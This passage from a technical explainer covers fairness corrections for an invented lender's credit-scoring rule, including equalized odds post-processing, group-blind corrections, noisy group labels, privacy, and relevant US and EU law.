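When the rule can't use the group, the most accurate fair score may no longer lead to the most accurate fair decisions. Divol and Gaucher proved, for two groups, that the equivalence then holds at every cut-off only if the approved sets are nested, meaning that nobody refused under a lenient standard is approved under a stricter one. When the rule can use the group, the sets are always nested, because a stricter standard raises the required rank equally in both groups. When it can't, the best rule adjusts each person's cut-off according to how strongly their file suggests one group or the other. As the lender tightens its standard, that adjustment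 can change faster than the standard, and someone whose file strongly suggests the favored group may move from refusal to approval. If this happens, applying a cut-off to the best fair score gives a suboptimal decision rule for at least one ratio of costs.

The agreement also holds only for demographic parity. At the cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.35, the lender approves 72.7% of people who repay in the larger group and 80.9% in the smaller. Before the correction, the larger group had the advantage, at 78.1% against 60.9%. A reduction for equalized odds would use different penalties for approving people who repay and people who default, and no single shared distribution of scores can reproduce the effect.

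## What happens when error rates, not approval rates, must be equal?

Equalized odds requires good payers to have the same chance of approval in every group, and defaulters to have the same chance as defaulters in other groups. The lender doesn't know who will repay when it decides. A barycenter correction gives the same new score to everyone in a group who had the same old score, so it can't adjust their scores differently depending on who will repay.

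A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good payers approved against the share of defaulters approved, for every possible cut-off. A barycenter correction keeps the order of scores within each group, so it changes which cut-off produces each point on a group's curve but not the curve itself. If the groups' curves differ, no order-preserving correction can equalize both error rates at every cut-off.

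The invented lender's groups have different curves. At a cut-off of $t$ on the original scores, the larger group's false positive and true positive rates are

$$\left(\frac{(1-t)^2}{0.64},\ \frac{1-t^2}{0.96}\right),$$

and the smaller group's are

$$\left(\frac{(1-t)^2-0.04}{0.96},\ 1-\frac{t^2}{0.64}\right).$$

The curves meet at the corners, where the lender approves everyone or nobody, and cross at one other point. At that point, the cut-offs are 0.567 for the larger group and 0.433 for the smaller, and both groups have a true positive rate of 70.7% and a false positive rate of 29.3%.

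Equalized odds is also harder to apply when the outcome is a quantity such as a salary. For this reason, the software package for barycenter corrections described in *EquiPy* (2025) supports only demographic parity.

### Finding a point that every group can reach

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues works directly with the ROC curves:

1. Draw each group's ROC curve from records of scores, groups and outcomes.
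2. Fill in the convex hull of each curve, which is the curve plus every point on a straight line between two of its points. A lender reaches a point on such a line by choosing at random between two cut-offs.
3. Take the intersection of the hulls. These are the pairs of error rates that every group can reach.
4. Find the cheapest point in the intersection.
5. For each group, find the cut-off, or the random mixture of two cut-offs, that produces this point.

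Let $\gamma_0$ be the false positive rate, $\gamma_1$ the true positive rate and $D_a$ the hull of group $a$. With costs $c_{FP}$ for approving a defaulter and $c_{FN}$ for refusing a good payer, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{\gamma\,\in\,\bigcap_a D_a}\ c_{FP}\,P(Y=0)\,\gamma_0 + c_{FN}\,P(Y=1)\,(1-\gamma_1).$$

Under a mixture of two cut-offs, the lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. Preparing the rule requires recorded outcomes, which the barycenter method doesn't need, but applying it requires only a person's score and group. If the base predictor is close to the Bayes score, the corrected rule is also close to the best possible rule.

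For the invented lender with equal costs, the lowest-cost point lies on the larger group's curve, close to where the two curves cross. It has a cut-off of 0.551, a true positive rate of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 31.5%. The lender could make slightly better decisions for the smaller group, so it has to worsen them to equalize the error rates. One way is to approve members of that group who score above 0.463, refuse those below 0.371 and toss a fair coin for the rest, who make up 11.5% of the group. The overall error rate is then 29.28%. Using the crossing point instead would avoid all coin tosses and raise the error rate only to 29.31%, which many lenders would probably accept.

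Equal opportunity, which compares only good payers, needs no random decisions when scores are continuous. The two groups' points must be at the same height but can differ horizontally, so each can stay on its own ROC curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the best rules for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. Each rule uses one cut-off per group on the true probability. These criteria each equalize one rate, whereas equalized odds equalizes two.

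### When one group holds back the others

Coin tosses matter much more when a predictor works well for one group and badly for another. Suppose a base predictor answers only "approve" or "refuse", two groups are the same size, and half of each would repay. The correction then consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of answer and group, and a linear program finds the best ones (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019, *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*).

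| | Well-predicted group | Poorly predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved before | 90% | 70% |
| Defaulters approved before | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate before | 10% | 30% |
| New chance of approval after "approve" | 75% | 100% |
| New chance of approval after "refuse" | 25% | 0% |
| Good payers approved after | 70% | 70% |
| Defaulters approved after | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate after | 30% | 30% |

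The poorly predicted group's hull lies entirely inside the other group's, so the intersection is the smaller hull. The point with the lowest loss in it is the poorly predicted group's original point. To move the well-predicted group there, we approve its members with probability $p_1$ when the predictor answers 1 and $p_0$ when it answers 0. These probabilities must satisfy $0.9p_1+0.1p_0=0.7$ and $0.1p_1+0.9p_0=0.3$, which gives $p_1=0.75$ and $p_0=0.25$.

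Decisions stay the same for everyone in the poorly predicted group. In the other group, the lender rejects a quarter of the people it had good reason to approve and lends to a quarter of those it had good reason to refuse. Cruz and Hardt point out that with more than two groups, requiring exactly equal error rates can keep every group but one below its best attainable accuracy.

The size of the poorly predicted group does not affect this result. Even if the group made up only 1% of applicants, equalized odds would require an error rate of 30% for everyone, up from 10.2% overall. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because the extra errors hurt the lender, who can reduce them only by predicting better for the worst-served group. But the errors also hurt applicants who can do nothing to improve the predictor. In the example, a fifth of the well-predicted group's good payers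 lose their loans.

The same effect explains why equalized odds cost the lender much more profit than equal opportunity on the 2003 credit scores. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers. Equal opportunity let the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, while equalized odds did not. Lending also became more cautious, so good payers of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

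### Allowing a small gap

Cruz and Hardt extended the method to allow a tolerance $r$. Each group $a$ now has its own point $\gamma^{(a)}$ in its own hull, and the points need only be close together:

$$\min_{\gamma^{(a)}\in D_a}\ c_{FP}\,P(Y=0)\,\gamma_0 + c_{FN}\,P(Y=1)\,(1-\gamma_1)$$

subject to

$$\left|\gamma^{(a)}_y-\gamma^{(b)}_y\right|\le r \quad \text{for every pair of groups and } y=0,1.$$

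The overall rates are weighted averages of the group rates, $\gamma_y=\sum_a P(A=a\mid Y=y)\,\gamma^{(a)}_y$. A hull computed from data is a polygon, so all the constraints are linear and standard software can solve the problem. Cruz and Hardt published their implementation as the Python package error-parity.

In their illustration, exact equality required coin tosses and a tolerance of 0.05 did not. A group needs coin tosses only if its point is inside its hull and not on the ROC curve. The tolerance lets each group move toward its own best point, and once every group reaches its curve, a fixed cut-off for each is enough. For the invented lender, a tolerance of just 0.3 percentage points achieves this. These are the lender's best options:

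| Condition | Cut-offs (larger, smaller) | Good payers approved | Defaulters approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 78.1%, 60.9% | 39.1%, 21.9% | 28.75% |
| Equalized odds within 5 points | 0.529, 0.430 | 75.0%, 71.1% | 34.7%, 29.7% | 28.98% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.529, 0.400 | 75.0%, 75.0% | 34.6%, 33.3% | 29.14% |
| Exact equalized odds | 0.551, mixed | 72.5%, 72.5% | 31.5%, 31.5% | 29.28% |
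| Demographic parity | 0.55, 0.35 | 72.7%, 80.9% | 31.6%, 39.8% | 29.69% |

A small tolerance helps little when the curves are far apart. With the yes-or-no predictor above, a tolerance of 5 points lowers the well-predicted group's error rate from 30% to 25%, but its members still face a lottery. Only a tolerance of 20 points, the whole original gap, would end the lottery.

### The reduction's cut-offs

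The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues adjusts the cost of approving someone according to both group and outcome. Let $\lambda_{a,y}$ be the net price on the approval rate of people in group $a$ with outcome $y$, $p_{a,y}$ their share of the data, and $p_y$ the share of everyone with that outcome. The adjustment is

$$\delta_{a,y}=\frac{\lambda_{a,y}}{p_{a,y}}-\frac{\sum_b\lambda_{b,y}}{p_y}.$$

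Among good payers, the adjustments average to zero when weighted by group size, and the same is true among defaulters.

Now suppose the reduction runs on a finished model's calibrated scores. The expected cost of approving someone with score $s$ is

$$(1-s)(1+\delta_{a,0})+s\,\delta_{a,1},$$

and the expected cost of refusing them is $s$. Approval is the cheaper answer when

$$s\ \ge\ t_a=\frac{1+\delta_{a,0}}{2+\delta_{a,0}-\delta_{a,1}},$$

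as long as the denominator is positive. This is again one cut-off per group. If the adjustment is the same for both outcomes, the formula becomes the cut-off for demographic parity, $(1+\delta_a)/2$.

For the invented lender with a tolerance of 5 points, only the gap among defaulters reaches the limit, so the adjustments for good payers are zero. Approving a defaulter costs 0.12 more in the larger group and 0.25 less in the smaller. The formula gives a cut-off of 1.12/2.12, or about 0.53, for the larger group and 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, for the smaller. The linear program gives the same cut-offs.

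Under exact equality, the adjustments in the larger group are 0.50 for defaulters and −0.22 for good payers, which gives the cut-off of 0.551. In the smaller group they are −1 and 1, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero. Approving someone in this group then has the same cost as refusing them, namely their score $s$, whatever that score is. The adjustments therefore no longer determine a rule for this group. Only the fairness constraints determine how to mix the possible rules, and this mixing produces the coin tosses.

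Near these values of the Lagrange multipliers, a small change in a multiplier can move the smaller group's cut-off a long way. For example, the cut-off is 0.40 when the group's adjustments are −0.98 and 0.97, but 0.67 when the second adjustment rises to 0.99. A reduction may therefore return a mixture of very different rules, which is another reason to allow a small gap between the groups' error rates.

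A reduction that retrains the model may also raise the worst-served group's ROC curve, by finding features that predict better for that group.

### Bringing groups closer at every cut-off

The hull method fixes decisions for one ratio of costs. If the lender later changes its cut-offs, it has to solve the problem again. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, wanted one set of scores that would be nearly fair at all cut-offs. They use geometric repair, the same blend of original scores $f$ and barycenter scores $f^*$ that Chzhen and Schreuder used to relax demographic parity:

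$$f_\lambda=(1-\lambda)f+\lambda f^*.$$

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to equalize another rate, such as the true positive rate. They measure unfairness by the average gap between two groups over all cut-offs $\tau$ from 0 to 1:

$$U(\lambda)=\int_0^1\left|\mathrm{TPR}_a(\tau;f_\lambda)-\mathrm{TPR}_b(\tau;f_\lambda)\right|d\tau.$$

They proved that this gap is a convex function of $\lambda$, so a one-dimensional search finds its minimum. The integral equals the average distance between the scores of the two groups' good payers when matched by rank. Each person's score changes linearly with $\lambda$, and repair never changes the order within a group, so the pairs stay the same and the difference within each pair is also linear in $\lambda$. The absolute value of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions.

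With $\lambda=0.65$ and a cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender approves about 74.7% of good payers in both groups, whereas full repair would favor the smaller group. At a cut-off of 0.7, the same $\lambda$ reduces the gap between the groups' approval rates for good payers from 29.7 percentage points to 5.0.

The search is guaranteed only to find the best amount of repair. Repair preserves the order of scores within each group, so it leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged and cannot achieve equalized odds at every cut-off unless the curves already match. Even when the average gap across cut-offs is small, the gap at the cut-off a lender uses can be larger. The proof that no other correction offers a better trade-off with accuracy applies only to gaps in approval rates, with lost accuracy measured by how far the scores move from their original values. Choosing $\lambda$ for an error rate requires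 outcome data, although repair itself does not.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the method on American income data. With race as the group and logistic regression as the base predictor, the repair reduced the average gap in true positive rates from 0.219 to 0.025 and the worst gap at any cut-off from 0.430 to 0.068. The area under the ROC curve for the whole population, which measures how well the scores rank people, fell from 0.834 to 0.816.

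Their evidence for equalized odds is weaker. In a second test, with sex as the group, the average gap fell only from 0.035 to 0.032. They also measure this criterion by adding the false negative and false positive rates, and comparing groups on that sum can miss a violation. At the invented lender's original cut-off of 0.5, the sum is 60.9% in both groups, even though the groups' true positive and false positive rates each differ by 17 points.

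### Predictive parity and several criteria at once

Finding the values that every group can reach also works for predictive parity, which the reduction cannot impose. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) require the repayment rate among approved people to be equal across groups, as well as the rate at which refused people would have repaid if they had received loans. Applying a cut-off to a calibrated score does not ensure this. With a cut-off of 0.5, 75% of approved applicants in the invented lender's larger group repay, compared with 65% in the smaller group.

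For each group, Benger and Ligett map every pair of repayment rates that some rule based on the score can produce. They then trace the boundary of the region the groups share and choose the best point on it. Their method handles scores with a finite number of values and may randomize.

Applying the same idea to the invented lender gives cut-offs of 0.45 for the larger group and 0.65 for the smaller. In both groups, 72.5% of approved people repay and 32.5% of refused people would have repaid. The error rate is 29.69%, the same as under demographic parity, but the lender now approves 68.8% of the larger group and 18.8% of the smaller. The smaller group has lower scores overall, so its members need a higher score for those approved to be as likely to repay, on average, as those approved in the larger group. The correction doubles the original gap in approval rates and moves both cut-offs in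 the opposite direction from equalized odds.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* presents a method for meeting several such criteria approximately at the same time. It searches over each group's true positive and false positive rates within the ROC hulls. If a share $\pi_a$ of group $a$ would repay, its approval rate is

$$\pi_a\mathrm{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\mathrm{FPR}_a,$$

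which is linear in the two error rates. The repayment rate among approved people is $\pi_a\mathrm{TPR}_a$ divided by that expression, which is not linear. The method therefore fixes a central repayment rate, like the central rates in LinearPost. This makes the constraint linear, and a linear program finds the best error rates. The method repeats this for a grid of central rates and keeps the best result.

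The last step produces decisions with the chosen rates. The method applies a separate cut-off to each group and, with some probability, replaces the resulting decision with a biased coin toss. It chooses the cut-offs and coins so that this step changes as few decisions as possible.

One test imposed demographic parity, equalized odds and equal repayment rates among those approved, each with a tolerance of 0.05. (The income data had five groups.)

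| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Income, before | Income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gap among those approved | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gap among those refused | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

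The "gap among those approved" is the difference between groups in how often approved people have the positive outcome, and the gap among those refused is defined the same way. The test did not constrain the gap among those refused, which grew sharply in both data sets. Accuracy was within about a point of the best that any correction of the same scores could achieve on the test data, so most of the loss comes from combining the criteria, not from the search. On the income data, LinearPost kept accuracy at 0.78 when it imposed only demographic parity, with gaps of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two error rates. But its gap among those approved was 0.35, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from closing that gap.

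The random step changed only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on the income data. These figures exclude decisions changed by the group-specific cut-offs, so they understate how many people the whole correction affects.

Another test on the income data required groups to have equal true positive rates, equal outcome rates among approved people, and equal outcome rates among refused people, with a tolerance of 0.10. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in approval rates between groups doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

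## Does the correction need to know each person's group?

A lender can apply a barycenter map, or a separate cut-off for each group, only if it knows which group an applicant belongs to. Often it doesn't know, or isn't allowed to use the information. Some corrections can be applied without knowing the applicant's group, but all of them need group labels at some stage. The lender may need labels on past files to fit the correction, on each new applicant to apply it, and on a sample of decisions to audit the result.

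| Method | Labels to fit | Label to apply | Labels to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One cut-off per group on a finished score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduction that retrains the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group-blind post-processing | Yes, to train a group predictor | No | Yes |

A reduction that retrains the model doesn't need group labels for new applicants, because the learner can leave the group out of the features. Group-blind post-processing keeps the base predictor and replaces the missing group label with an estimate.

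### A cut-off that varies with the file

When the applicant's group is missing, LinearPost, the method of Xian and Zhao, relies on a second model to predict the probability that a person with file $x$ belongs to each group. For yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity, the cut-off becomes an average of group cut-offs $t_a$, weighted by those probabilities:

$$t(x)=\sum_a P(A=a\mid X=x)\,t_a.$$

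Suppose the invented lender may not use an applicant's group but knows which of two districts the applicant lives in. The northern district is home to 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller. Within each group, district is unrelated to score, and knowing the district doesn't improve the score's prediction of repayment. Among applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.8, someone from the north has a 96% chance of belonging to the larger group, and someone from the south has a 25% chance.

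The best values of $t_a$ are 0.5875 for the larger group and 0.2375 for the smaller. Averaging them with these probabilities gives a cut-off of 0.575 in the north and 0.325 in the south. (Scores above 0.8 or below 0.2 reveal the group, but the correction changes no decisions there.)

| What the lender uses | Cut-offs | Approval rates (larger, smaller) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, no correction | 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 28.75% |
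| Score and group | 0.55 and 0.35, by group | 56.25%, 56.25% | 29.69% |
| Score and district | 0.575 and 0.325, by district | 56.25%, 56.25% | 30.39% |

The district rule reaches parity, but its cut-offs must be further apart than the group rule's, because a lower cut-off in the south also admits members of the larger group who live there. Reaching parity adds 1.64 points of error under the district rule, compared with 0.94 under the group rule.

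For equalized odds, the second model must predict group and outcome jointly, for example the probability that an applicant belongs to the smaller group and would repay. Xian and Zhao suggest either learning this joint probability directly or multiplying two simpler predictions, one for the group and one for the outcome given the group.

### Why the group predictor must be calibrated

A lender without labels on new applicants estimates each group's approval rate from the predicted probabilities. If $g(x,a)$ is the true probability of belonging to group $a$ and $h(x)$ is 1 for approval, then

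$$P(h=1\mid A=a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(X,a)\,h(X)]}{P(A=a)}.$$

This estimate is right as long as the predictions match, on average, the true share of each group among the people the rule approves, even if they are wrong about individual applicants. The rule depends only on a person's score and predicted group probability, so a predictor meets this condition if it is calibrated among people who have the same values of both.

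The group predictor's calibration has to take the score into account. A predictor that gave every applicant a 75% chance of belonging to the larger group would be right on average across all applicants, but it would make every possible rule look fair, and the lender's 25-point gap would remain. Xian and Zhao therefore recommend calibrating the group predictor on extra labeled data when the lender wants a high level of fairness.

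They also bound how far the gap can exceed the permitted tolerance when the predictor is poor. The excess is at most twice the average error in the predicted probability, divided by the group's share of the population. For the invented lender's smaller group, an average error of two percentage points allows up to 16 points of extra gap. This is a worst case, but the guarantee is weakest for small groups because the bound divides by the group's share.

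### Fair scores without the group

The barycenter result also has a group-blind version. For two groups, Divol and Gaucher proved that the most accurate fair score depends on two numbers from each file. One is the group-blind Bayes score $\eta(x)$, the true average outcome for people with that file. The other measures how much the file reveals about the group:

$$\Delta(x)\ \propto\ \frac{P(A=1\mid X=x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(A=2\mid X=x)}{p_2}.$$

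With two groups, this is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability of belonging to group 1 and that group's share of the population. The best fair score again solves a barycenter problem, but moving a person to a new score $y$ now costs

$$\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

When the solution matches two people, it moves the score further for the one whose file reveals more about their group, because moving that score does more to close the gap. Suppose it matches two applicants to the invented lender, who score 0.8 and 0.5. The first has a 95% chance of belonging to the larger group, 20 percentage points above that group's share of applicants. The second has a 35% chance, 40 points below. Both receive a score of 0.7, so the second person's score moves twice as far as the first's. If the files revealed the group with certainty, the same calculation would weight the two scores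 by 0.75 and 0.25, as in the standard barycenter formula. Someone whose file reveals nothing about their group keeps their original score.

Working out who matches whom is harder when the correction can't use each person's group. If the group is known, a person's rank within it determines the match, but Divol and Gaucher found no such formula for the blind case. Their theorem describes the best score but not how to calculate it from data.

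The blind score also loses a protection for individuals, because unlike the standard map, it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Divol and Gaucher proved that if every file could belong to either group and the original scores are unfair, no fair blind score can preserve the order within both groups. Suppose one did. Matching ranks within each group would then convert each fair score back into an original score. Since any file could come from either group, the two groups' conversions would have to agree. The fair scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the original scores would too, which contradicts the assumption that they are unfair.

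For a practical procedure, a lender can turn to Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. Their method handles any number of groups and allows a tolerance for each. It starts from a base predictor and a group predictor, and restricts the corrected scores to a grid of values $y_\ell$. A person with file $x$ receives $y_\ell$ with probability proportional to

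$$\exp\left(\beta\left[\sum_a \theta_{\ell,a}\left(1-\frac{P(A=a\mid X=x)}{p_a}\right)-(\eta(x)-y_\ell)^2\right]\right).$$

The squared term favors grid values close to the original score. The multipliers $\theta_{\ell,a}$ make a grid value more or less likely for people who resemble group $a$. A large $\beta$ makes the choice almost deterministic. The procedure adjusts the multipliers using one unlabeled file at a time and doesn't have to store the files.

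The violation of parity shrinks with the square root of the number of files, but it is also proportional to

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_a\frac{1-p_a}{p_a}}.$$

This is about 1.8 for the invented lender and would be about 10 if the smaller group made up 1% of applicants. The bound on the violation also includes the group predictor's error, and collecting more unlabeled files does not reduce that error. On law school grades and community crime rates, the method matched or outperformed the 2019 reduction for regression. The reduction's runs took 13.5 hours on a laptop processor.

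### The cost of not knowing

Blindness can reduce accuracy even for a lender with unlimited data. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) proved in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if a blind rule and a rule with group cut-offs approve the same share of each group, the rule with group cut-offs is at least as accurate, because it approves the people most likely to repay in each group.

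The Lagrange multiplier also reflects this loss. For the invented lender, it rises from 0.075 when the group is known to 0.131 when only the district is known, because each point of fairness then requires changing more decisions.

A lender with limited data also has to learn the rule, and Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, measured how much harder this is without the group. They studied equal opportunity between two groups with a permitted gap of $\alpha$. Part of the error from learning the rule is proportional to the multiplier divided by the square root of the sample size. The multiplier never exceeds 1 when the group is known, but it can grow like $1/\alpha$ in some populations when the group is unknown, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points could make this part of the error about 20 times as large. Predicting the group adds further error,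 which a large multiplier also magnifies.

These results concern the distance from the best blind rule, so they don't include the accuracy lost by using that rule instead of group-specific cut-offs. They are also for worst-case populations. When a person's recorded features reveal their group almost perfectly, a blind rule loses little accuracy.

Hou and Zhang's own algorithm is designed to keep the gap within $\alpha$ with a chosen probability at any sample size, whereas most methods guarantee this only as the sample grows. It does so by requiring the gap on the calibration data to be below $\alpha$ by some margin. With 1,000 good payers from each group, the margin in their proof is nearly 12, although a gap can't exceed 1. In their simulations, they therefore used a smaller margin that the proof doesn't cover.

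In one simulation with 1,000 calibration records, no group label at prediction time and a permitted gap of 8 points, the algorithm's gap averaged 4.3 points, with a 95th percentile of 9.1. Its error rate was 31.2%, compared with 26.3% for the best possible blind rule. A rival method had an error rate of 27.2%, but the 95th percentile of its gap was 20.2 points. Much of the algorithm's extra error thus comes from controlling the gap more reliably, which matters to a lender that will fit its rule only once.

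### People who resemble the other group

Blind rules reach parity by treating people according to what their files suggest about their group. Lipton and colleagues object that this still treats people differently by group, but less accurately and in a way that is harder to see. It can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In the district example, the correction takes a loan away from a member of the smaller group who lives in the north and scores 0.55, while it gives one to a member of the larger group who lives in the south and scores 0.35.

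Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired based only on work experience. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to satisfy parity without using sex as an input learned to favor long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected less experienced men with long hair.

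Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a disparity by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The blind method then rejected 43 applicants in the test half of the data whom the unconstrained model would have admitted. Five of them were women, all with files that looked typical of men. This happened even though the other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance.

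Group cut-offs were only slightly more accurate here than the blind method at the level of parity the blind method reached. At the same accuracy, the women's admission rate was 77.6% of the men's under the blind method and 78.3% under group cut-offs. The blind method could get no closer to parity, but group cut-offs came close to equal rates while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. This difference is partly due to the particular training method, which approximated the parity constraint.

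Proxies can also create bad incentives for both developers and applicants. A developer can improve a blind rule by collecting features that predict the group but are unrelated to the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a blind admissions rule can favor applicants to sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalize applicants to more male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The rule would discourage women from entering the fields where they are least represented.

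The main reply is that many decision-makers don't have the better option. Divol and Gaucher point out that the law may prohibit using the attribute directly, or it may be unavailable at prediction time. For such a lender, the alternative to a blind correction may be no correction, which in the example means keeping a 25-point gap.

A blind rule can also avoid taking approvals away. If the lender leaves the northern cut-off at 0.5 and lowers the southern one to 0.25, it approves 65.6% of each group, including everyone in the smaller group whom it would have approved before, and everyone in the larger group too. The error rate rises to 31.1%. People in the north with scores just below 0.5 could still complain that riskier applicants in the south get loans.

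### Averaging over both groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a correction that needs no group label for the applicant. It runs the base predictor twice on the same file, once with each value of the group, and averages the results:

$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\left(f(x,0)+f(x,1)\right).$$

The claim is true at decision time. But the base predictor must take the group as an input, so its developer needed group labels for the training records. If a vendor's model does not use the group, both runs give the same score and the correction does nothing.

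The proof of demographic parity assumes that the other features are independent of the group. If so, any score that uses only those features already satisfies parity, and running the model with the group fixed at 0 would work just as well. Real features are rarely independent of the group. On American income data, averaging reduced the gap in positive predictions from 18.7 to 11.6 points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest. On COMPAS, gaps of 13 to 16 points remained. Accuracy fell by at most about 0.6 points on these two data sets.

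Arévalo and Oliva also offer a certificate for equalized odds, but it is wrong. They claim that, among people with the same outcome, the remaining gap between the groups' average scores is at most half the average change in score when the group input switches. If a model ignores the group, switching that input never changes the score, so the bound is zero. Yet the invented lender's scores could come from such a model, and its good payers average 0.69 in the larger group and 0.53 in the smaller. In their proof, they confuse a difference between two sets of people with the effect of switching one person's group label. A lender that relied on the certificate could declare a model fair despite such a gap.

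Averaging may still be better than deleting the group and retraining, because a model trained with the group as an input may rely less on stand-ins such as the district. However, averaging removes only one source of disparity and doesn't limit the total.

### Wrong labels and private labels

The district in the lender's example can also represent a faulty record of group membership, in which one label in ten is wrong in each group. If the lender treats these records as correct and fits a cut-off for each recorded group, it will choose 0.543 and 0.40. Approval rates will then be equal across the recorded groups, but the rates for the true groups will be 58.9% and 48.2%, a gap of 10.7 percentage points.

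If the lender had correct labels for a sample of past files, it could instead treat the faulty record as one more feature. It would then choose 0.575 and 0.325 and reach true parity. A modest set of reliable labels for fitting can therefore help more than a faulty label on every applicant.

Faulty group labels also distort audits. In this example, if a decision rule doesn't use the recorded group and the recording errors are unrelated to its decisions, the measured gap is 71% of the true gap, so a measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of about 7. For equalized odds, Awasthi and colleagues identified conditions on the recording errors under which post-processing with faulty labels still reduces the true violation.

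People may be more willing to disclose their group if the correction can't expose them. Differential privacy formalizes this protection by requiring that changing one person's record change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy.

A lender can make a barycenter map private by sorting each group's scores into bins and adding random noise to the counts. Computing the map from the noisy counts doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With $\epsilon=1$ and 20 bins, the standard Laplace noise shifts the count of people below the middle bin by about 9, which is 1.8% of a group of 500 but 18% of a group of 50. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but makes the scores coarser.

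In a reduction, the group labels affect the costs in every round, so the lender must protect both the measured violations and the learner's output each time. If it divides $\epsilon$ equally among 50 rounds, each round needs 50 times as much noise as a single calculation. More careful accounting reduces the extra noise, but the lender still has reason to use few rounds. Fitting a few cut-offs from one noisy table requires adding noise only once.

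### What the law allows

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants for their race or sex. Exceptions include monitoring of home loans and lenders' tests of their own compliance. Outside home lending, a lender may therefore have to estimate each applicant's group even for an audit.

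Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A barycenter map applied by race to such a test would adjust scores in this prohibited way. A blind rule avoids the explicit adjustment but could still be unlawful because, as Lipton and colleagues note, the ban on disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through proxies.

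Disparate impact is a separate kind of liability. It applies to neutral practices that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, so it gives companies a legal reason to look for disparities. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring their own claims under it. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B.

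Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and recruitment, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. This permission suits using group labels to fit and audit a correction much better than using them routinely in decisions about individuals.

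In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new Article 4a and extending it to more systems and to the organizations that use them. Because of these proposals, a company should check the current wording of Regulation B and the AI Act before it collects or uses group labels.

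## When does correcting a finished model cost more accuracy than retraining it?

Correcting a finished model loses more accuracy than retraining it under a fairness constraint when the model has discarded information needed for a fair rule. A correction that uses only the model's score and the group label cannot recover that information. Retraining can, but training under a constraint is harder than choosing cut-offs and introduces its own accuracy losses.

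### The unavoidable part and the rest

Let $\mathrm{err}^*$ be the lowest error possible without a fairness constraint, $\mathrm{err}^*_{\text{fair}}$ the lowest error of any fair rule that can use the whole file, and $\mathrm{err}_S$ the lowest error of any fair rule that uses only the base score and the group. The excess error of a corrected model $\hat h$ then has three parts:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat h)-\mathrm{err}^* = \underbrace{\mathrm{err}^*_{\text{fair}}-\mathrm{err}^*}_{\text{price of fairness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}_S-\mathrm{err}^*_{\text{fair}}}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{err}(\hat h)-\mathrm{err}_S}_{\text{imperfect correction}}$$

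Even the best fair rule loses some accuracy by satisfying the fairness constraint. A retrained model can use information that the finished model's score leaves out, but its accuracy is limited by its own model class and by imperfect training.

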